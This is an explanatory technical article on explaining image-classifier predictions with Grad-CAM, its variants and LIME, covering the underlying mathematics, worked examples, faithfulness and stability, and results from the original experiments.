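# Feature attribution and model simplification: Grad-CAM and LIME as two ways to explain a prediction

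## Explaining a single prediction of a trained model

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for what the photograph shows. Suppose it labels a picture of a grey, thick-furred animal standing in snow "wolf". The ears and muzzle would be a good reason for that label, but the snow would not, because a classifier that relies on snow will also label a husky in snow "wolf". The label alone doesn't show which features the classifier used, and neither does high accuracy on test photos if the wolves in those photos mostly stand in snow as well.

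Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that studies how to explain what models do. Two of its best-known methods, Grad-CAM and LIME, both date from 2016, and both explain a single prediction of a trained model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and defined explaining a prediction as showing a person words or pictures that convey how parts of the input, such as patches of an image, relate to the model's output. An explanation therefore describes the model's behaviour, and it can be good even when the model wrongly labels an animal as a wolf.

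The snow case resembles a real experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a wolf classifier to rely on snow, to see whether people would notice. Similar problems also arise unintentionally in practice. Their paper cites a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the class the model had to predict. A model trained on such data can do well on held-out records from the same source and fail on records from anywhere else. Someone reading through its predictions would have a hard time noticing the problem, but an explanation that lists "patient ID" among the reasons reveals it.

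### From pixels to class scores

To a classifier, a photo is a long list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes about 150,000. The classifier is a function that takes this list, $x$, and computes one number for each class it knows. That number is the class score, $S_c(x)$ for class $c$. A last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

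$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Explaining a class's score is different from explaining its probability, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose the scores are 5 for wolf, 3 for husky and 1 for sled, and there are no other classes. The probability of wolf is then 87%. If a change to the photo lowers the husky score to 1 and leaves the other scores the same, the probability of wolf rises to 96%. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman generated images to bring out a single class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), they used the score because lowering the scores of the other classes is enough to raise a class's probability.

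Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, a type of classifier. These networks are made of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A convolutional layer slides a set of small pattern detectors across its input and records how strongly each pattern is present at each position. Each detector produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. If a detector responds to pointed ears, its feature map has high numbers in the cells where the wolf's ears are and low numbers elsewhere. The network learns these patterns during training. Early layers tend to pick up edges and colours, and later layers combine them into something more like object parts.

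The grids also get coarser along the way. In VGG, a widely used network, the feature maps of the last convolutional layer measure 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a whole block of the photo. The next part of the network, which engineers call the head (*Designing Network Design Spaces*, 2020), turns the feature maps into class scores. In many networks the head contains fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input and the grid disappears. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) therefore expected the last convolutional layers to be the best ones to examine, because the patterns there are about as meaningful as they get and the grid still records where they are.

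### Weights, gradients and superpixels

Some models need no special method to explain them. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$S(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n + b$$

In a linear model, raising $x_3$ by one raises the score by its weight $w_3$, whatever the other inputs are. Suppose a linear wolf detector has two inputs, how pointed the ears are (weight 0.4) and how much snow there is (weight 2.5), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights show that its score depends mostly on snow. A deep network has no such fixed weight for each pixel, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of all the others.

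It does have something similar for one photo at a time. A gradient is the change in an output per small change in one number, with everything else held still. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the wolf score by 0.03, the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel is 3. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, computes the gradients for all the pixels in a single pass backwards through the network. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out what these numbers amount to. Close to a given photo $x_0$, the network behaves approximately like a linear model,

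$$S_c(x) \approx w^{T}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

and the weights of that linear model are the gradients. The idea of using them as an explanation is a little older: *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) already defined the explanation of one decision as the gradient of the class probability at that input. The catch is in the word "close". A gradient describes what happens when a pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. It needn't say much about what would happen if the snow were gone altogether.

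Single pixels also make poor units for an explanation, because knowing that pixel 31,407 contributed to "wolf" is of little use to a reader. A superpixel is a connected patch of similar pixels that a method treats as one feature, such as an ear, a strip of snow or part of a flank. *Superpixels* (2016) traces the term to work by Ren and Malik in 2003, and justifies the grouping on the grounds that pixels are only a by-product of how a camera digitises a scene and that large images have too many of them for a lot of algorithms to handle. A 224-by-224 photo has 50,176 pixels but may break down into about fifty superpixels. Many algorithms for finding superpixels exist, and they don't all draw the same borders. *A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation* (Barcelos, Belém and colleagues, 2024) compared twenty of them.

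Once the image is divided into superpixels, one can test how the classifier responds when the ear is removed. Every pixel must have a value, so the removed patch has to be filled with something, such as grey, black or a blurred version of the original. This filler is the reference value.

### Two families of explanation

Grad-CAM and LIME both give post-hoc explanations, meaning that they explain an already trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Both methods are also local, meaning that they explain one prediction rather than the model's behaviour as a whole. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) illustrates local explanation with the question "Why was this example classified as a car?" Local and global explanations can differ. For example,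 snow might determine how a model classifies one photo of a wolf but play no part when the wolf is standing on bare rock.

Where they part ways is in the access they need. Grad-CAM is model-specific, since it reads feature maps and gradients from inside the network. LIME is model-agnostic: it only needs the outputs for inputs of its own choosing, and it would work the same way if the thing inside were a network, a thousand decision trees or a person with a lookup table. This has practical consequences. A hospital that buys diagnostic software from a company and never sees the inside can still run LIME on it, provided the software returns its scores. It cannot run Grad-CAM. (Access is independent of the other distinctions, as Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, stress, although most methods in their field happen to be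 post-hoc, local and model-specific.)

Grad-CAM and LIME also represent different families of methods. Grad-CAM is a form of feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a number for its importance to the model's output. For images, a heatmap usually shows these numbers, with stronger colour over more important areas. Grad-CAM uses the gradients of a class score to weight each feature map in a late layer, sums the weighted maps, and overlays the result on the photo as a coarse heatmap.

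Model simplification explains a model through a simpler one, called a surrogate, fitted to imitate the original either everywhere or near one input. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) describes this as building a whole new system from the trained one, with less complexity and similar performance, and classifies LIME as an example. LIME greys out random selections of superpixels, collects the original model's outputs for the altered photos, and fits a small linear model to them, giving more influence to photos that are more like the original. Local fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the original model's near the input. LIME also fits the definition of feature attribution, because its weights are numbers attached to parts of the photo.

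How often researchers use each method depends on the field. In dental imaging, Grad-CAM is far more common than LIME. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, of which 36 used Grad-CAM and two used LIME. Many studies use neither. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 of 213 studies included any explanation method, though Grad-CAM and LIME were among the most common choices in those 40.

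### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model used to compute its output. Suppose a heatmap for the wolf photo highlights the animal, most strongly its face. Painting out the animal and leaving the snow barely changes the wolf score, but when the animal is placed on green grass instead, the score drops sharply. The heatmap lacks faithfulness because it highlights the animal when the model used the snow.

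Faithfulness is a matter of degree. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) considered it unproductive that researchers kept proving explanation methods unfaithful by finding a counterexample. An explanation only approximates what the model does, so it has to lose information and will always be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a certain model and task, or for a certain region of inputs.

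Plausibility is how sensible an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the classifier relies on the snow in the same photo, and another heatmap correctly shows this by colouring the snow and leaving the animal blank. A zoologist would probably say that the explanation tool is broken, although the fault is in the classifier. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that an odd-looking explanation can come from an error in either the model or the explanation method, and that people can't tell which by looking at it.

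Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when something that should not matter changes. Imagine brightening the wolf photo by an amount no eye would notice. The class scores stay where they were, but the heatmap jumps from the ears to the paws. Or imagine running a method that relies on random samples twice on the same photo and getting two different sets of important patches. Nauta and colleagues keep these apart as continuity (similar inputs should get similar explanations) and consistency (identical inputs should get identical ones). For continuity, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) proposed a local measure, which Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, write as

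$$L_x = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}_x} \frac{\lVert e_x - e_{x'} \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Here $e_x$ is the explanation for input $x$, and $\mathcal{N}_x$ is a set of inputs close to $x$. A large value means that some small change to the input produced a large change in the explanation. This doesn't always mean the explanation is flawed. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) notes that measures of this sort assume the model is smooth. If the model's behaviour changes abruptly between two nearly identical photos, a faithful explanation should change abruptly too.

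Stability alone is easy to achieve, even with a method that ignores the model. A method that coloured the middle of every photo would be perfectly stable, and its explanations would often be plausible because photographers tend to put the animal in the middle.

A person looking at a heatmap can see how plausible it is, but not whether it is stable or faithful. Checking stability requires more explanations to compare. Faithfulness is even harder to check. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge it by looking, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they wouldn't need the explanation. Anybody who has the network's file can read every number in it, but there is no agreed account of what it takes for millions of numbers to "use" the snow. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests like the painting-out above. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give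 conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't solve this problem. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would do better at their task, even though every explanation was made up.

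Researchers often check explanations only by looking at them. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that a third evaluated it only with examples that seemed reasonable. Al-Hammad and colleagues list the evaluation of explanations as only qualitative in 27 of their 61 dental studies. *Explainable AI in healthcare* describes a study that trained a classifier on 12,446 CT images of kidneys and presented explanations from both LIME and Grad-CAM. The researchers reported no quantitative check of faithfulness or stability, but suggested that the explanations could make clinicians more willing to accept the system. They may well be right, but the explanations could have this effect even if the heatmaps were wrong.

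## How Grad-CAM turns gradients into a heatmap

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) extends an older method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which uses a network's weights to compute a heatmap but only works if the network has one particular kind of head. For those networks, the CAM heatmap is an exact breakdown of the class score. Grad-CAM produces a similar heatmap for networks with other heads, though the breakdown is usually approximate.

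### Class Activation Mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed CAM for a head with just two steps. The first step, global average pooling, replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with the average of its cells. The second is a linear layer that multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results. Every class has its own weights, so a feature map that responds to pointed ears could have a large weight for "wolf" and a weight near zero for "sled". Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a map, and $w_k^c$ for the weight of map $k$ for class $c$. The class score is then

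$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

These are all sums, so the order of adding makes no difference. Adding up the maps at each cell first gives

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. The average of its cells is the class score, so each cell shows exactly how much that part of the grid adds to or subtracts from the score. (A linear layer normally also has a constant term, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it hardly affected accuracy.) Enlarging the grid to the size of the photo gives a heatmap. In one of their examples, a photo of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat part below it.

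Many networks have a more complicated head. VGG, for instance, ends in three fully connected layers. To use CAM on it, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer and the two-step head, then trained the network further on 1.3 million photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The share of test photos for which the network's top guess was wrong rose only slightly, from 31.2% to 33.4%. The bigger problem is that the heatmap explains the altered network, so it can't show why the original VGG labelled a photo "wolf".

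### The algorithm

Selvaraju and colleagues got around this by taking the weights from gradients, which backpropagation can compute for almost any head. Grad-CAM works as follows:

1. Choose a class $c$ and a convolutional layer. Run the photo through the network and keep the layer's feature maps.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map, $\partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
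3. Average the gradients over each map's cells. This gives one weight per map:
$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results, and replace negative values with zero:
$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$$
5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the photo.

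Computing the heatmap takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Methods that classify many altered copies of the photo are typically at least ten times slower.

A tiny network is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose its last convolutional layer has two feature maps of two by two cells. The first responds to a wolf-like muzzle and the second to a curled tail, which huskies tend to have and wolves don't:

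$$A^1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The head averages each map and applies the weights 2 and −1 for "wolf". Both averages are 1, so the wolf score is $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 1 = 1$.

Now for the gradients. Raising any one cell of $A^1$ by 1 raises that map's average by a quarter, and therefore the score by 0.5. The gradient is 0.5 in all four cells, so $\alpha_1 = 0.5$. In the same way, $\alpha_2 = -0.25$. The weighted sum is

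$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -0.5 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

The four cells add up to 1, the wolf score. ReLU then sets the two negative cells to zero, leaving only the 2 in the top left, so the heatmap colours the muzzle and leaves the tail blank.

CAM would have used the weights 2 and −1 directly and given a grid with the same pattern but values four times as large. In a network with this kind of head, Grad-CAM is CAM divided by the number of cells, followed by a ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues state in their main text that the two sets of weights are equal, but the derivation in their appendix includes the factor $1/Z$. This factor doesn't change the picture, because software rescales the values before drawing them.

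### Why each step is there

With a two-step head, all the cells of a feature map have the same gradient, so averaging loses nothing. With fully connected layers, the gradients can differ from cell to cell and from photo to photo, and the cells of the grid no longer have to add up to the score. Selvaraju and colleagues describe $\alpha_k^c$ as a partial linearisation of the part of the network after the chosen layer. The idea is the same as approximating the network by a linear model close to one photo, except that the inputs are the cells of the feature maps instead of pixels, and all the cells in a map share one weight. Averaging also discards where in a map the gradient was high, so a later method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient.

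The class in step 1 doesn't have to be the one the network predicted. One can compute a "husky" heatmap for a photo that the network labelled "wolf", and comparing it with the "wolf" heatmap is often more informative than either alone. The gradient should be that of the class score, but Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found implementations that use the probability, which is often easier to obtain when the model comes from somebody else. This changes the explanation, because a feature map that raises only the husky score has no effect on the wolf score but lowers the probability of "wolf". Its weight in the "wolf" heatmap is therefore zero if the gradient is taken from the score and negative if it is taken from the probability.

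People usually choose the last convolutional layer because it has the most meaningful patterns of any layer that still has a grid. Selvaraju and colleagues made "tiger cat" heatmaps from a series of layers in VGG and an older network, AlexNet, and the heatmaps from shallower layers located the cat progressively less well. A late layer also leaves less of the network for the gradients to approximate.

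Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to show only what counts in favour of the class. They reasoned that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the photo, which is true of the tail in the example. But the ReLU also hides that the tail cut the wolf score from 2 to 1, so a reader who sees only the muzzle will think the evidence for "wolf" was stronger than it was. Captum, a software library of explanation methods, leaves out the ReLU by default and keeps the negative values, so two people who both report "Grad-CAM" may have computed different things.

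Enlarging the grid adds no information. Software blends neighbouring values to make the heatmap look smooth, but a heatmap made from VGG's 14-by-14 grid still contains only 196 separate numbers. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM heatmaps to help train a network that outlines objects, the network missed some bicycles, possibly because their frames were too thin for the grid.

Rescaling has a cost too. If the highest cell always gets the strongest colour, a class with a tiny score can have a heatmap as vivid as that of the winning class. (Selvaraju and colleagues got clear "cat" and "dog" heatmaps even after tampering with a photo until the network was almost certain it showed an airliner.)

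### Guided Grad-CAM and negated gradients

To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, an older method that computes gradients all the way back to the pixels. At every ReLU, it passes back only positive gradients, and only where the ReLU's output was positive. This produces a sharp image of edges and textures, but the image is almost the same for every class. Given a photo of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation highlights both animals for either class.

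Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this drawing, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap. In the "tiger cat" picture, the dog disappears and the cat's stripes, ears and eyes remain. The stripes come from the drawing, which barely depends on the class, and Grad-CAM contributes only the region. The picture therefore doesn't show that the network recognised the tiger cat by its stripes, though it may have.

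A smaller modification negates the gradients. In the worked example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and after the ReLU the heatmap shows 0.5 in both cells of the right-hand column, which the ordinary heatmap left out. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing the highlighted region should make the network more confident in the class. Here, hiding the curled tail would raise the wolf score.

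### The original experiments

The first test used ImageNet's localisation task, which requires a correct label and a correct box around the object. Selvaraju and colleagues ran an unaltered VGG on the validation photos, kept the parts of each Grad-CAM heatmap above 15% of its maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected piece. The "top-1" error is the share of photos where the network's first guess fails, and the "top-5" error is the share where all of its first five fail.

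| Method (network) | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (VGG) | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM (altered VGG) | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Pixel gradients (VGG) | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM is slightly better than CAM on top-1 localisation and slightly worse on top-5. The top-1 lead may have little to do with the heatmaps, because a wrong label counts as a localisation error, and CAM's altered network gets the label wrong three percentage points more often. That difference is larger than Grad-CAM's 0.69-point lead. The result shows that Grad-CAM can locate objects about as well as CAM without rebuilding the network. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because if a classifier relies on snow to identify an object, a heatmap that correctly highlights the snow fails this test.

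Selvaraju and colleagues used the same task to check their design choices, but with one crop of each photo instead of ten, which raised Grad-CAM's top-1 error to 59.65%. Without the ReLU, the error rose to 74.98%. Taking each map's largest gradient instead of its average made almost no difference (59.96%). Using the absolute values of the gradients reduced the error to 58.19%, but the researchers thought the heatmaps looked slightly worse. They also pointed out that most ImageNet photos contain only one class, so mixing up classes in a heatmap doesn't increase the error on this task.

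A second test therefore used photos with exactly two labelled kinds of object. Selvaraju and colleagues showed explanations for one of the two to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and asked which object each explanation depicted. The test covered 90 pairs of photo and category, with nine answers for each explanation. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing would give about 50%, so Guided Backpropagation was no better than guessing. Guided Grad-CAM helped, though workers still got nearly four in ten wrong.

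Another group of 54 workers saw explanations from both VGG and the less accurate AlexNet, for photos that both networks had labelled correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. The workers could tell which network was better without seeing either make a mistake, but their scores were already most of the way there with the older method, Guided Backpropagation.

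Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They covered one patch of a photo at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting map with the heatmap. Over 2,510 photos, the rank correlation between the two maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. A value of 1 would mean both maps ranked the locations in the same order. Grad-CAM scored higher than the older methods, but 0.254 is low. If covering patches is a good guide to what the network used, Grad-CAM's ranking of the regions was often quite different from the true one.

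In the best-known case study, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other photos from the search engine but got only 82% right on a separate test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training photos, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of photos per class the same, a retrained network got 90% right on a more balanced test set, and its heatmaps highlighted things like white coats and stethoscopes.

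The repair worked, which is decent evidence that the heatmaps had pointed to a real problem. They didn't need to be precise, because a colour blob over a face was enough reason to count the men and women in the data, and that count confirmed the suspicion.

### Variants for convolutional networks

Since 2016, other researchers have proposed dozens of modifications to Grad-CAM. Most keep the weighted sum of feature maps but calculate the weights differently. *FD-CAM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows this by writing them all as one formula.

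Grad-CAM++ was a response to photos with several objects of the same class. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, give an example with three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which 15, 4 and 2 cells respond to parts of the object. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, the Grad-CAM weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the objects in the second and third maps fade from the heatmap merely because they are small. Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and gives each remaining one its own coefficient:

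$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} a^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

Ideally the coefficients would compensate for size, so that all three maps end up with the same weight.

In practice, the Grad-CAM++ coefficients seem to do very little. When Lerma and Lucas computed them for VGG on 10,000 photos, nearly all were close to 1/2. With coefficients of 1/2, the three maps in the example would keep their 15 : 4 : 2 ratio, and the small objects would still fade. Lerma and Lucas also tried Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. To compare the methods, they darkened each photo wherever the heatmap was weak and measured the probability the network gave to the right class. This probability was 24% higher with Grad-CAM++ and 16% higher with the modified Grad-CAM than with plain Grad-CAM. When they computed the gradients from probabilities instead of class scores,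 the gains were 27% and 25%. Any advantage Grad-CAM++ has therefore comes mostly from ignoring negative gradients.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed gradients altogether in *Score-CAM*. One reason was saturation. Once a feature is strongly present, adding more of it hardly changes the score, so its gradient can be near zero even though removing the feature would change the score a lot. They also found feature maps whose weights were in the wrong order. In one photo, the map covering an animal's head had the largest weight of three, but showing the network only that part of the photo raised the class score the least. Score-CAM uses this check to set the weights. It enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask that hides the rest of the photo, and takes the network's output for the masked photo as the map's weight. This requires a separate run of the network for each feature map, and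 the last convolutional layer of VGG has 512.

Wang and colleagues tested the heatmaps by hiding the half of each photo where the heatmap values were lowest. The network's confidence in its class fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. But the test is very similar to how Score-CAM picks its weights, so we would expect Score-CAM to do well.

Ablation-CAM (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) was also proposed in response to criticism of gradients. It alters the feature maps instead of the photo, switching off one map at a time and measuring how far the class score falls. In the worked example, switching off the muzzle map lowers the score from 1 to −1, a fall of 2. Switching off the tail map raises it from 1 to 2, a fall of −1. These falls are in the same proportion as the Grad-CAM weights because the head is linear and both maps have the same average. With a more complicated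 head, the two methods can disagree.

LayerCAM gives up on having a single weight per map. Every cell gets its own positive gradient as its weight, as *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) sets out:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

*LayerCAM*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, weights individual cells to make earlier layers usable. It combines heatmaps from several layers, so that the late ones show roughly where the object is and the early ones add detail. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also weights individual cells and merges layers of different resolution, mainly to locate small objects better.

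Li and colleagues compared all five methods on 2,000 ImageNet photos with the same VGG network. Their "insertion" measure adds the photo's regions back in order of importance and is high if the class probability recovers quickly. "Deletion" removes the regions in that order and is low if the probability falls quickly.

| Method | Where the weights come from | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
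|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of each map | 0.536 | 0.112 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted positive gradients of each map | 0.532 | 0.109 |
| Score-CAM | Output for the photo masked by each map | 0.542 | 0.106 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in score without each map | 0.550 | 0.101 |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradient of each cell | 0.539 | 0.102 |

Ablation-CAM does best on both measures, but the best and worst methods differ by less than 0.02 on each. These numbers aren't much of a reason to switch for someone already using Grad-CAM on a network like VGG.

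### Vision transformers and multimodal models

Many image models are now vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the photo into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It then updates the tokens layer by layer through attention, which lets each token take in information from all the others. Often the head computes the class scores from an additional class token.

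The simplest way to apply Grad-CAM is to put the patch tokens back into a grid and treat each position in their lists as a feature map. If the head uses only the class token, the patch tokens from the last layer have no effect on the score and their gradients are all zero, so the tokens must come from an earlier point in the network. Even then, each token contains information from the entire photo, so the token at the wolf's position may partly describe the snow. In a convolutional network, a cell's position is a better guide to what it describes.

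Another option is to display the attention itself, since the network already computes how much the class token takes from each patch. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 methods in the CAM family, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) warn that a token can receive a lot of attention and still be unimportant for the final class. They describe a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that instead starts from the class score and passes relevance backwards through every layer, including the connections that bypass attention.

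Prompt-CAM, from 2025, makes a transformer's attention more meaningful by adding a learned token for each class to the already trained model. The attention between a class's token and the image patches serves as that class's heatmap. This is useful for telling apart similar species, where the relevant trait may be a small area of colour. As with CAM, however, the heatmap describes a model with newly trained parts, not the original one.

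Finer-CAM, also from 2025, explains the difference between two class scores, such as $S_{\text{wolf}} - S_{\text{husky}}$. An ordinary "wolf" heatmap highlights thick fur, but Finer-CAM does not, because thick fur supports both classes equally and cancels out. Eshghi and colleagues report that this improved the localisation of birds and cars for Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and LayerCAM. The user has to choose a sensible class to compare with, because "wolf" minus "sled" would highlight the fur again.

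Grad-CAM needs little adaptation for multimodal models, which handle text as well as images, because it can explain any output that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a model that answers questions about photos. Asked for the colour of a fire hydrant, the model answered "red", and the heatmap highlighted the hydrant's red lower part. The heatmap for the answer "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap. They also compared heatmaps for 1,374 questions with records of where people looked to answer them, and found a rank correlation of 0.136, slightly better than chance.

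For CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image, this matching score replaces the class score. The heatmap then depends on how the text is worded, and "a wolf" and "a wild animal in winter" may give different heatmaps for the same photo. Score-CAM is slow on a model of this size. Its variant gScoreCAM is about eight times faster because it uses gradients to select the most promising feature maps and runs the masking step only on those. Some models output only a list of features, with no class or matching score. For these, DiffCAM (2025) compares the photo's features with those of a set of reference photos and highlights the regions responsible for the difference.

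Other recent methods use a second model. S2C, for example, trains a classifier with the help of SAM, a model that outlines objects, so that the heatmaps follow the objects' borders. Eshghi and colleagues list "mixed-source evidence" among the weaknesses of these methods. A heatmap that stops neatly at the wolf's outline looks more convincing than a 14-by-14 blur, but the outline may reflect what SAM has learned about animal shapes and have little to do with how the classifier predicted "wolf".

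## How LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses only the model's outputs, whereas Grad-CAM uses a network's feature maps and gradients. LIME fits a small linear model to the original model's outputs for many altered copies of one input, and its coefficients are the explanation.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input $x$ as

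$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\big]$$

The explanation is the simple model $g$ for which the two terms on the right add up to the least. The symbols mean the following:

- $f$ is the original model. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is the probability of the class in question, whereas Grad-CAM normally uses the class score.
- $G$ is a family of simple models, such as linear models or short decision trees, and $g$ is one member of it.
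- $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of an altered copy $z$. The closer $z$ is to $x$, the higher the weight.
- $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$, with errors near $x$ counting most.
- $\Omega(g)$ measures how complicated $g$ is, for instance by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.

Ribeiro and colleagues chose linear models for $G$. The input to the linear model is a list of zeros and ones, $z'$, with a 1 for every feature that the copy keeps and a 0 for every feature that it lacks. For a photo with fifty superpixels, $z'$ has fifty entries, and the unaltered photo is a list of fifty ones. The linear model's output, $g(z')$, is a weighted sum of these entries plus a constant. (The 2016 paper leaves out the constant, but the code that Ribeiro released includes it.)

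The first term of the objective is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the copies:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A copy at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance $2\sigma$ has a weight of 0.02, so with a small $\sigma$ only nearly intact copies have much weight.

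For linear models, $\Omega$ is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ features and infinite if it uses more, which strictly limits the length of the explanation. Finding the best $g$ would take too long, because there are more than ten billion ways to pick ten superpixels out of fifty. LIME therefore looks for a good solution by first choosing the features and then fitting their weights.

### The algorithm

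1. Divide the input into features that a person can understand, such as words, superpixels or ranges of values in a table.
2. Make many copies of the input, switching off a random selection of features in each. In the 2016 paper, the number of features kept is random too, so some copies are almost intact and others almost empty.
3. Run the original model on every copy and record the probability of the class.
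4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original input.
5. Select $K$ features. The paper uses Lasso, a kind of linear regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero.
6. Fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities by weighted least squares, using only the selected features.
7. Read the coefficients. A positive one means that the feature raises the probability of the class, according to the linear model.

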